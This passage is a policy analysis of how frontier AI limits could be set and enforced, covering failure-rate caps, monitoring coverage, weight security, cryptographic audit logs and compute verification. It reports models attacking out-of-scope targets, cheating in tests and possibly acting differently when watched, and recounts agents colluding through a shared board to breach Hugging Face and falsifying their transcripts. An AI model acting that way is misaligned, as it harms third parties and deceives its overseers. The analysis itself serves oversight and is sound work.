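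Repeated test runs are expensive for agents. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on another AISI test took about 15 hours and cost $168, so 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. AISI ran that test 12 times with GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 22%.

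Whether Astra would have broken a legal cap depends on the conditions the law specifies. AISI tested a pre-release version in a simulation and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections in the version it released. The 29.2% therefore measures how the model behaves without those protections, not the product's failure rate. A law could reasonably cap either rate. The product's rate matters more for ordinary customers, while the rate without protections shows what might happen if someone stole the weights or the classifiers failed.

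The law would also have to define what counts as a failure. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A developer could argue that those runs should not count as failures. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

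Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave different rates. An AISI review covered 122 runs, 35 of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, which went beyond the scope of the test in one (2.9%). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the model cheated in 12.6% of runs in AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet a 5% cap on the first measure and exceed it on the second. The two tests count different kinds of misconduct, and the first rate comes from so few runs that the upper bound on the true rate is about 13%.

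AISI's main reservation is that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. This could distort the rate in either direction, since a model might behave well because it suspects a test, or attack more freely because it thinks no real system is at risk. AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### Capping the probability of catastrophe

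A law could instead cap the estimated probability that a model contributes to a catastrophe, which is the limit closest to what the public cares about. But nobody can measure this probability directly, since there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count, so the estimate has to come from a chain of assumptions.

In a simplified biological attack scenario, an analyst might put each of three probabilities at 1% to 10%: that a capable group tries to use the model in a given year, that the model then provides decisive help, and that the attack causes a catastrophe. Multiplying them gives an annual chance of catastrophe between one in a million and one in 1,000. If the cap is one in 100,000, whether the developer complies depends on which figures it chooses from these plausible ranges.

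Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new events may produce a broad range rather than a clear threshold. Other industries make better estimates because they have data. To judge a medical device, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration combines the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that a malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed. Clinical trials provide evidence for these estimates.

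No single body is well placed to estimate the risk from AI. The developer knows the model best, but a government may know more about who is planning an attack. Raman and colleagues would make developers responsible for estimating the risk of sudden catastrophes and have regulators decide how severe a harm society will accept. They add that evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but present methods are far from meeting that standard.

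A developer can also lower its risk estimate without reducing the danger by leaving out a scenario, for example by counting biological attacks but not the theft of its model's weights. A mandatory estimate would still be useful, because others could see which assumptions the developer relies on and dispute them. It is much less suitable as a legal test for whether a model may be released.

### Requiring a share of agent activity to be monitored

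Monitoring is easier to measure. A law could require developers to monitor, say, 99% of what their agents do, with people or other models checking for forbidden actions. The developer would calculate this share from its own logs, and an outsider could confirm it only if those logs were complete.

The share of agent activity that a company monitors depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in a month, of which 990,000 are short customer requests and 10,000 are long internal research projects. If the company monitors every customer request but none of the research projects, it has monitored 99% of tasks, but the share of agent hours could be less than half. Agents also have the most time and access to do damage in the research projects.

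AISI's review of 122 runs shows why an average can mislead. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the tests, most of which came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5. A company could monitor nearly all of its agents and still miss the one responsible for most of these actions.

A developer could also meet the number with poor monitoring. It might count an action as monitored if software recorded it, even if nobody examined the record, or use a cheap monitor that rarely raises an alarm. To prevent this, a regulator could plant forbidden actions in the logs and measure how many the monitor catches. The law would then need two numbers, one for coverage and one for detection. Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that monitoring and sandboxing (confining an agent to an isolated environment) could become less reliable as models improve.

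### Requiring a security level for stored weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A security requirement would therefore specify the kind of attacker the developer must be able to keep out, from a lone criminal to a hostile state. It would not set a maximum rate of theft, because nobody can count the thefts that the developer fails to notice.

Under the EU Code, each provider sets its own "security goal", naming the attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders and its own staff, and then adopts suitable protections. It may replace a protection listed in the Code with an alternative that achieves the same purpose. A law could set a fixed requirement by specifying which attackers providers must withstand at each tier of capability.

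This parameter is easier to check than the probability of catastrophe because independent specialists can inspect the protections and try to break in. But a company could pass an inspection and still be vulnerable to attackers, for example if it guards its main store of weights well but has weaker protection for the copies on servers that answer customers' requests. The requirement should therefore cover every copy of the weights.

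Publishing the weights is a more drastic way to escape the requirement. The Code's security commitment ends when the weights become publicly downloadable, and the state laws cover only unreleased weights. These limits make sense because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, but the law then needs a separate rule on when a developer may publish them.

### Fixed limits or flexible plans

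Like capability thresholds, these limits could soon be out of date, which is the main practical argument for flexible plans. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. A law that used this test to separate ordinary models from dangerous ones would have needed replacing almost at once.

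A fixed numerical limit, such as a cap on failures on biological requests, may also lead a company to neglect a new danger that legislators did not foresee. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's planning duty as a way to learn, because developers' disclosures provide evidence for later policies. A legislature could set limits once it knows which measurements are reliable.

The argument against waiting for good measurements is that companies would set their own limits in the meantime. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set conservatively because the evidence is poor. Where a developer would set a threshold at the level of a human expert, they suggest setting it halfway to that level, especially for models whose weights will be public.

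They also object to judging a new model only by how much risk it adds compared with models already available. If each of five successive releases is 20% riskier than the one before, each increase may look tolerable, but the last model carries about two and a half times the original risk. A company that writes its own framework can choose this baseline, whereas a fixed limit stays the same when a competitor releases something more dangerous.

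A company can also loosen a limit it has already set, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards its models need. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

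The argument for this exception is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful companies continue and overtake it. This argument is serious, but every company in a close race can make it, and if they all do, none of them pauses. It therefore supports a common limit more strongly than it supports having no limit. A law that binds all the leading developers removes much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, although they could still fall behind competitors abroad.

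The state laws would not prevent such a change. SB 53 and SB 315 require a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither requires a regulator's approval. Read literally, they would let a developer drop a limit on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. Under the EU Code, a signatory could not openly reserve the right to release a model with unacceptable risks if a competitor was ahead, but it could revise its definition of "acceptable".

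A legislature could set different rules for frequent and rare failures. A fixed cap suits failures frequent enough to show up in a few dozen runs, like those AISI found in Astra. For rarer failures, which no practical test can rule out, developers could continue to write their own limits but would have to give notice before loosening them. Requiring 30 days' notice before a change, instead of an explanation up to 30 days after it, would give the regulator time to object while the old limit still applied.

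## How cryptographic audit logs work and what they prove

Suppose a law requires developers to give 30 days' notice before loosening a safety limit, and to report every run of a safety test. To enforce these duties, a regulator needs records of what happened and when, but the developer keeps them. A cryptographic audit log lets an outsider detect whether the developer later changed a record.

### What a developer could log

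A frontier developer's log could include:

- the start and end of each training run, with the planned and actual compute
- each safety evaluation, with the model version, the test conditions and the result
- each change to a safeguard, such as switching off a classifier, and who made it
- each approval, with the name of the person who gave it and the evidence they had
- each action an AI agent takes inside the company, with the command that ran and its result

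Staff or software add entries to a log as events happen, before anyone knows which ones will matter. Someone writes an incident report after something has gone wrong and selects the events that seem relevant. An audit is an independent body's judgement of whether the developer did what it promised. Both the report and the audit depend on the log, so a developer that can secretly rewrite its log can mislead the readers of both.

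### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of a document gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each new entry also covers the hash before it:

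new chain hash = hash of (previous chain hash, new entry)

This can be followed by hand with a toy function that multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a developer logs four entries with the fingerprints 12, 47, 85 and 26, and the chain starts from 0. The first chain hash is 3 × 0 + 7 × 12 = 84. The second is 3 × 84 + 7 × 47 = 581, which gives 81. Later, the developer changes the second entry from "3 failures" to "no failures", and its fingerprint changes from 47 to 60.

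| Entry | Fingerprint | Original chain hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run starts | 12 | 84 | 84 |
| Safety test finds 3 failures | 47, then 60 | 81 | 72 |
| Staff change a safeguard | 85 | 38 | 11 |
| Manager approves release | 26 | 96 | 15 |

If the developer changes only the entry, the log still contains the old chain hash of 81, but anyone who recalculates it gets 72. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small program that keeps such a chain. Each of the 2,000 trials edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and the program detected the change every time. Because the mathematics already guarantees this result, the trials confirm only that the program works as designed.

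The guarantee has a large gap, which Nakrani acknowledges. A developer that controls the file can also recalculate every later hash. The new chain of 84, 72, 11 and 15 is as consistent as the original, so only someone who already has the number 96 can tell that the log has changed. In AuditWeave, recording each entry takes about 39 microseconds in a log of 100,000, so rebuilding the whole chain would take about four seconds.

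### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the end of a chain, an auditor has to work through everything that follows it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter by combining the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. With the same four entries and the same toy function, the tree looks like this:

```
            54
          /    \
        65      37
       /  \    /  \
      12  47  85  26
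```

The left pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, and keeping the last two digits leaves 65. The right pair gives 3 × 85 + 7 × 26 = 437, which leaves 37. Combining these gives 3 × 65 + 7 × 37 = 454, so the root is 54. If the developer changes the second entry and its fingerprint becomes 60, the left pair gives 56 and the root becomes 27.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants proof that the log contains the safeguard change, whose fingerprint is 85. The developer needs to supply only 26 and 65. The auditor combines 85 with 26 to get 37, then 65 with 37 to get 54, which matches the root. The auditor has not seen the other three entries.

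Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion entries would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Timestamps and outside witnesses

Because a developer can write any date into its own log, signed timestamps come from an outside timestamping authority. The developer sends the authority a hash of the log entry, not the entry itself. The authority adds the time and signs the result with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature proves that the entry existed by that time, but not that the event it describes happened then. A developer can still log an approval on Friday and claim it was given on Monday, but it cannot get a signature dated Monday.

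Anchoring applies the same idea to the whole log. The developer regularly deposits its latest root with an outside party, such as a regulator. If the regulator has received a root of 54, the developer cannot later present the log with a root of 27 as the original. The developer can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor, so more frequent anchoring leaves less time for tampering. Storing one root a minute takes the regulator only about 46 kilobytes a day.

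A developer might also keep two different logs and show one to the regulator and the other to an auditor, which engineers call a fork. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different logs cannot end in the same hash unless someone breaks the hash function. This doesn't prevent a developer from keeping two logs with different hashes, so the regulator and the auditor have to compare the hashes they have received to catch a fork.

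Certificate Transparency shows that this can work on a large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. A careless or hacked authority can issue such a certificate to an impostor, so authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate, and regularly signs the tree's latest root. Anyone can ask for proof that a certificate is in the tree, or for a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

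The system depends on major browsers rejecting certificates that lack these signed timestamps, so a certificate authority gains little by failing to log a certificate. AI developers face no similar pressure to log a failed safety test. A law could create it by prohibiting the release of a model unless the regulator held a receipt for each required test. The contents of a developer's log would also have to stay largely confidential, whereas certificates are public anyway.

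In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several kinds of witness that could hold the roots, including timestamping authorities, transparency logs and public blockchains. They find a blockchain worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. A statute can name an intermediary, so a frontier AI law would have little need for a blockchain, except perhaps between governments that do not trust each other's institutions.

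### Integrity, order, completeness and truth

People often call a cryptographic log "trustworthy" without specifying which of four properties they mean:

- Integrity: nobody has changed an entry since the log received it.
- Order: the entries are in the sequence in which the log received them.
- Completeness: the log contains everything it should.
- Truth: each entry was accurate when someone or something recorded it.

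Hashing and anchoring protect the integrity and order of log entries. However, the order does not always show which action happened first, because two agents may act at the same moment and the log must still list one before the other. Agent Flight Recorder marks such actions as concurrent so that readers do not assume one caused the other.

Hashing does not ensure that a log is complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their system. If an action never reaches the recorder, the log will have no entry for it and the hashes will still match. Numbered entries can reveal a deletion, and a customer or contractor who keeps a signed receipt can demand to see the matching entry. An inspector can also compare the log with records that the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's records of compute use.

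A duty to register safety tests in advance also helps, and an anchored log makes it enforceable. If a developer must log and anchor the start of each run, it makes the entry before it knows the result. An auditor who finds 20 starts and only one result will ask about the other 19 runs. The developer could still rehearse the test without logging it, so the rule works best when an outside body holds the test questions.

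The truth of a log's entries is the hardest property to secure. If a lenient grader produces a wrong failure rate, the log preserves it just as it would the right one, in the same way that a tachograph preserves false rest periods. The hash may even make a false entry look more credible than it should.

An anchored log nevertheless makes lying harder, because a developer has to falsify an entry when it is recorded, before it knows what investigators will look for, and cannot change it later to fit other evidence. This helps much more against a company that starts hiding things only after an accident than against one that planned to deceive from the start.

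### What the systems of 2026 cost

Several research prototypes from 2026 give a rough idea of the overhead. Agent Flight Recorder records eight things about each action an AI agent takes, including what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It groups entries into batches of 100, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, links the tree's root to the previous batch and publishes the resulting 32 bytes on a blockchain.

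Logging an action typically takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. A million actions would take up 512 megabytes, and anchoring them would cost about $23 on a low-cost blockchain network or about $69,000 on the main Ethereum network. These prices are only indicative because they combine measured network use with assumed fees. If the agent acts once a second, anyone who takes over the machine can rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds unnoticed.

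Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested each part of the design separately. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. It missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. Adding Merkle trees made these changes detectable, but no version without anchoring detected a fork.

Software usually holds a log entry in memory briefly before saving it to disk, and a crash in that interval erases the entry after the action has already gone ahead. The other designs mostly leave this problem aside. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) addresses it with RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a log that returns a signed receipt stating whether the entry has reached the disk. Without waiting for the disk, the system handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it saved each entry first, it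 handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding processor threads did not help, because a single queue keeps the entries in order.

At 242 entries a second, a log can record about 21 million a day. That is enough for approvals, evaluations and safeguard changes, but not for every request to a popular chatbot. A developer could save important entries to disk immediately and accept a small risk of losing routine ones. Kao similarly suggests anchoring each high-stakes decision separately and routine events in batches. Batching cuts the cost of anchoring routine events by a factor of 10 to 100.

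| System | Typical time per entry | Outside witness | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 0.02 ms | None | Artificial events |
| Kao's prototype | 0.03 ms | Left to the user | Artificial events |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 ms | Public blockchain | Artificial events and 38 real agent actions |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms if saved to disk first | None | One rule-checking program on one computer |

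The developers tested these systems on different machines, so the times can't be used to rank the designs. Kao also works for a company with patent applications in this area. Performance claims for unreleased systems call for caution too, because Beshane reports that the released prototype of the first RuntimeGuard-AI did not reproduce the performance claimed for it. Still, an AI model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to produce an answer, so even a tenfold error in most of these figures would hardly matter. Connecting a log to every company system it should cover is probably a larger burden than the added processing time, but the prototype tests don't measure it.

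### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require frontier developers to keep cryptographic logs. The nearest provision, Article 12 of the EU AI Act, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection, so an ordinary log that its keeper can edit may comply.

Article 12 is also aimed at "high-risk" uses, mainly ones such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, rather than at the most powerful models. It would cover a bank's credit-scoring system but not the training run that produced the model inside it. Its duties do not apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

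In US states, a developer could promise in its frontier AI framework to keep an anchored log, and the state could then enforce that promise.

A legislature that wanted to go further would do best to start with evaluations, safeguard changes and release approvals. There are few of them, they matter most in a dispute, and an auditor can compare them with other evidence, such as the date a model became available. Agent actions are far more numerous, and an agent may have an incentive to falsify the record, as OpenAI found in 2026.

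### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate each agent from the others. About 1,200 agents used an internal software store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what the agents had done, which resulted in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own incident report on the same day as METR's. METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

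The investigators worked mainly from two records. The first was OpenAI's 20 July copy of the message board. About 1.2 million of its entries began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of some 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR could trace who had asked whom to do what by finding the transcripts in which agents wrote and read each message.

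Getting a complete set of transcripts took three visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. To test the larger collection, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely author or source for another six, but could not trace the last one. By the same calculation as for rare safeguard failures, one miss in 100 is compatible with a true rate of untraceable messages of up to about 4.7%. METR's conclusion that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity is reasonable, but a few agents could still be missing.

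An anchored log would have only partly helped with this. If OpenAI had given an outside party a daily root and a count of all transcripts, METR would have known how many existed and could have checked that none had disappeared. It would still have had to find the relevant ones among the transcripts of tens of thousands of agents.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions to check the method. Ordinary timestamps would have solved this without cryptography. The agents' computing environments also sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcripts. METR estimates this loss at about 3% to 4% of what the agents did after discovering the board. A log with numbered entries, stored outside those environments,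 would have revealed each gap and kept whatever it had received before the reset.

Tamper evidence would have been most useful for the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the software store, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. METR found no case of an agent successfully editing or deleting a message. It considers significant changes unlikely but could not rule them out. If OpenAI had given an outsider a root hash of the store's records every hour, investigators could have checked whether a message from 11 July was still the original.

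A hash would only have preserved the false entries, because they were already false when they were written to the transcript. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record. Detecting false entries requires a second record of what actually ran, made by software the agent cannot reach.

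The designs described above mostly protect accurate entries from later tampering. In this case, the agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions before any hash could protect them.

Better records would not have made OpenAI act sooner on the records it already had. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, preserved its storage and restarted the tests two days later. Hugging Face was then compromised between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the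 earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

Reading such records is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and left most of the analysis to AI agents because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators noticed only much later. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of what it read.

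The best check on the transcripts' accuracy came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face wrote its own technical account of the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported, and its date for cutting off the agents' access, 13 July, matches the transcripts. Agreement between separate records kept by two organisations with different interests is better evidence of what happened than any hash.

### Privacy, trade secrets and retention

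An outside witness needs only hashes, but a hash can reveal what an entry says. If an entry can only be "approved" or "rejected", anyone who sees its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this. The length of a record can also reveal its subject. In a hospital, for example, an unusually long record may indicate a scan. Kao therefore makes every item of evidence the same size, whatever the event.

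An auditor eventually has to see some of the log's contents. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can be given just three keys. But the system derives those keys from a single batch key, and a court that obtained it could read every entry in the batch.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when the evidence is a model's own reasoning. OpenAI let METR read the agents' raw reasoning but allowed it to publish only 30 excerpts, and METR had to paraphrase others. Agent Flight Recorder avoids the problem by not recording reasoning, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property. That would have lost important evidence in the Hugging Face case, where the reasoning showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

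*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use AI to help assess funding applications. The model runs in a protected area of a chip, which signs a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. The signed record links the application, model, scoring rules and result, so an auditor can confirm that the agency used the approved model without seeing its weights. A frontier developer could use the same method to show that the model it released is the one it tested, but the attestation would not show whether the test was adequate.

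Retaining log entries can conflict with data protection law, because people may have a right to have their data erased, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. One solution is to encrypt the entry and later destroy the key, which makes the contents unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The developer must also destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise be used to recreate the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this method satisfies the EU's data protection rules.

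Hashes are small enough to keep forever, but a hash without its entry proves only that some record once existed. The retention period therefore has to cover the entries themselves. If a law required developers to keep "the log" without mentioning its contents, a company could keep the hashes and delete the entries. The AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is generally six months, which is short for harms that take years to appear. Illinois's five-year retention rule covers audit reports but not the logs behind them.

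## How declared and hidden compute can be verified

A regulator that relies on training compute has to check that the figures developers declare are right and find out whether anyone has trained a large model without declaring it. It cannot find an undeclared training run by checking a log if the developer never entered the run there. Governments have built little to help with either task. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme all depend on figures that developers report themselves. None of them set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

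Hidden runs are harder to detect than declared figures are to check, because the regulator does not know where to look. When a developer declares a figure, the regulator knows the company, the model and the dates, and can ask for documents about each. To rule out hidden runs, it has to account for every cluster of chips large enough for one, including clusters abroad, and missing even one can make its conclusion wrong. A wrong declaration may also be an honest mistake, whereas a developer that hides a whole run has probably decided to break the law and will take care not to leave evidence.

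### Checking a declared figure

In the EU, the Commission can already demand much of the evidence, because providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute, training time and energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of compute with each other and with a third estimate that the regulator derives from energy use. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation.

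A smaller gap is weak evidence, because honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Electricity records might confirm that a developer ran 50,000 H100s for 90 days, but not at what utilisation. Over the typical range of 20% to 60%, the total could be anywhere from 7.8 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator still cannot tell whether the run passed the American threshold. To narrow the range, it needs the utilisation, the model's size or the amount of training data, all of which come from the developer. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot expose fraudulent documents.

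Cloud companies are a more independent source. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows how many it rented, for how long and how they were connected. These records give an upper bound on the size of a training run, since the developer may have used some of the chips for other work. The check is much less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. It also faces a legal obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The study therefore suggests a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove their own compliance. Honest developers may well do so, but the regulator would learn about the others only if it treated a refusal as a reason to investigate.

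A regulator can also infer compute from a model's test scores, as Epoch AI does. Given Epoch's average error, the method could catch a developer that declared a tenth of its real compute, but not one that declared two-thirds. A developer with unusually efficient training methods would also appear to have under-reported its compute.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

To find hidden runs, Erben and colleagues would start by mapping large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Regulators could also require chip sellers to report large sales, and use satellite images or energy data to look for unreported clusters. Erben and colleagues consider satellite and energy monitoring intrusive and would reserve it for high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

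Biden's order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A map based on these reports would have missed clusters a tenth as large, which could train a model past the EU's compute threshold in a month. The EU would need a much lower reporting threshold for its own map, which would include many more clusters.

A map also shows only who could have trained a large model. To learn who did, the regulator would have to ask each owner how it used its cluster, or hear from someone who worked there. A large run involves researchers, data-centre engineers and often a cloud company's staff, any of whom might report it. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act, and Erben and colleagues leave open whether reports about training compute need further protections. Whistleblowers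 can expose a false declaration as easily as a hidden run, so they are useful in more cases than most technical tools. But a regulator cannot control whether or when someone comes forward, and a lack of reports does not show that a company has complied.

### Technical tools in order of readiness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. Seven of them monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. "Deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built. The ratings are one researcher's assessment of the published literature, so classified or proprietary work may be further along.

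The table covers nine of the mechanisms that could help verify compute and shows how well each suits a national regulator and an international treaty with its own inspectors.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Fit for domestic regulation | Fit for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable | Strong | Limited |
| Workload classifiers | Deployable if the cloud customer cooperates, otherwise near-term | Strong | Partial |
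| Power metering | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Partial | Strong |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Partial | Strong |
| Customer identification | Near-term | Strong | Partial |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Partial | Strong |
| Attestation by trusted hardware | Requires R&D | Strong | Partial |
| Proofs of training | Requires R&D | Partial | Strong |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | Partial | Strong |

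Cloud billing records are the first evidence to check because cloud providers already keep them to charge customers and detect fraud. They list which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and often how much power and network traffic the work involved. Each provider has records only for its own customers, and none has records of chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

Workload classifiers are programs that use power use, network traffic and chip activity to infer whether a job is AI training, without looking at the customer's code. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but a classifier's usefulness also depends on how common training is. Suppose a general-purpose cloud runs 10,000 large jobs in a month, 100 of them AI training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so 84% of its alarms are false.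 The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when a customer tries to disguise training.

Power metering can detect a training run by its steady, heavy load. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A run on 50,000 modern chips would draw 70 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. A load that large is hard to hide from a grid operator, and the heat also shows up in infrared images. But a climate simulation can produce a similar load, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

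Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the total with the declared number. But visits take a lot of labour, and an inspector who comes twice a year learns little about what the chips do between visits.

Customer identification requires cloud companies to establish who is renting large amounts of compute, who owns the customer and what the compute is for, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Its main weakness, which banks also face, is that a customer can divide its work among several companies so that none of them sees the total unless they share information.

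The United States has made customer identification part of its export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If a data centre does not answer questions about its customers, the department treats it as potentially in violation. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies to far smaller customers than any of the frontier AI laws do. But it does not cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce it.

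A chip registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant chips in 2023, so a registry could record nearly all of the chips at the source. It could be combined with a location check, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates as near-term. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. By one estimate, setting up and running a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A registry and location checks would show where the chips are, but not what they are computing.

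### Trusted hardware, proofs and meters

The remaining three mechanisms would show what a chip has computed. The first is attestation, which Bicakci proposed for grant evaluation. A program runs in a protected area of the chip, where even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. A developer could use attestation to prove that a run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 already has secret keys fixed in the chip at manufacture and checks at startup that its internal software is genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates simple attestation on commercial hardware as near-term.

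Attesting a whole training run is much harder. The commercial systems the paper reviews could protect only one AI chip at a time, while a frontier run uses thousands together. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protected areas of ordinary processors, sometimes by measuring power use or timing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adds that the H100 has no sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge the chip's activity counters.

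Some companies are building verification products that work on existing chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that runs inside the protected area and reports only whether a chip is being used for training. Another company, Amodo Design, repeats parts of a computation and compares the results. Both methods need the inspected party's cooperation, and neither can find a hidden data centre.

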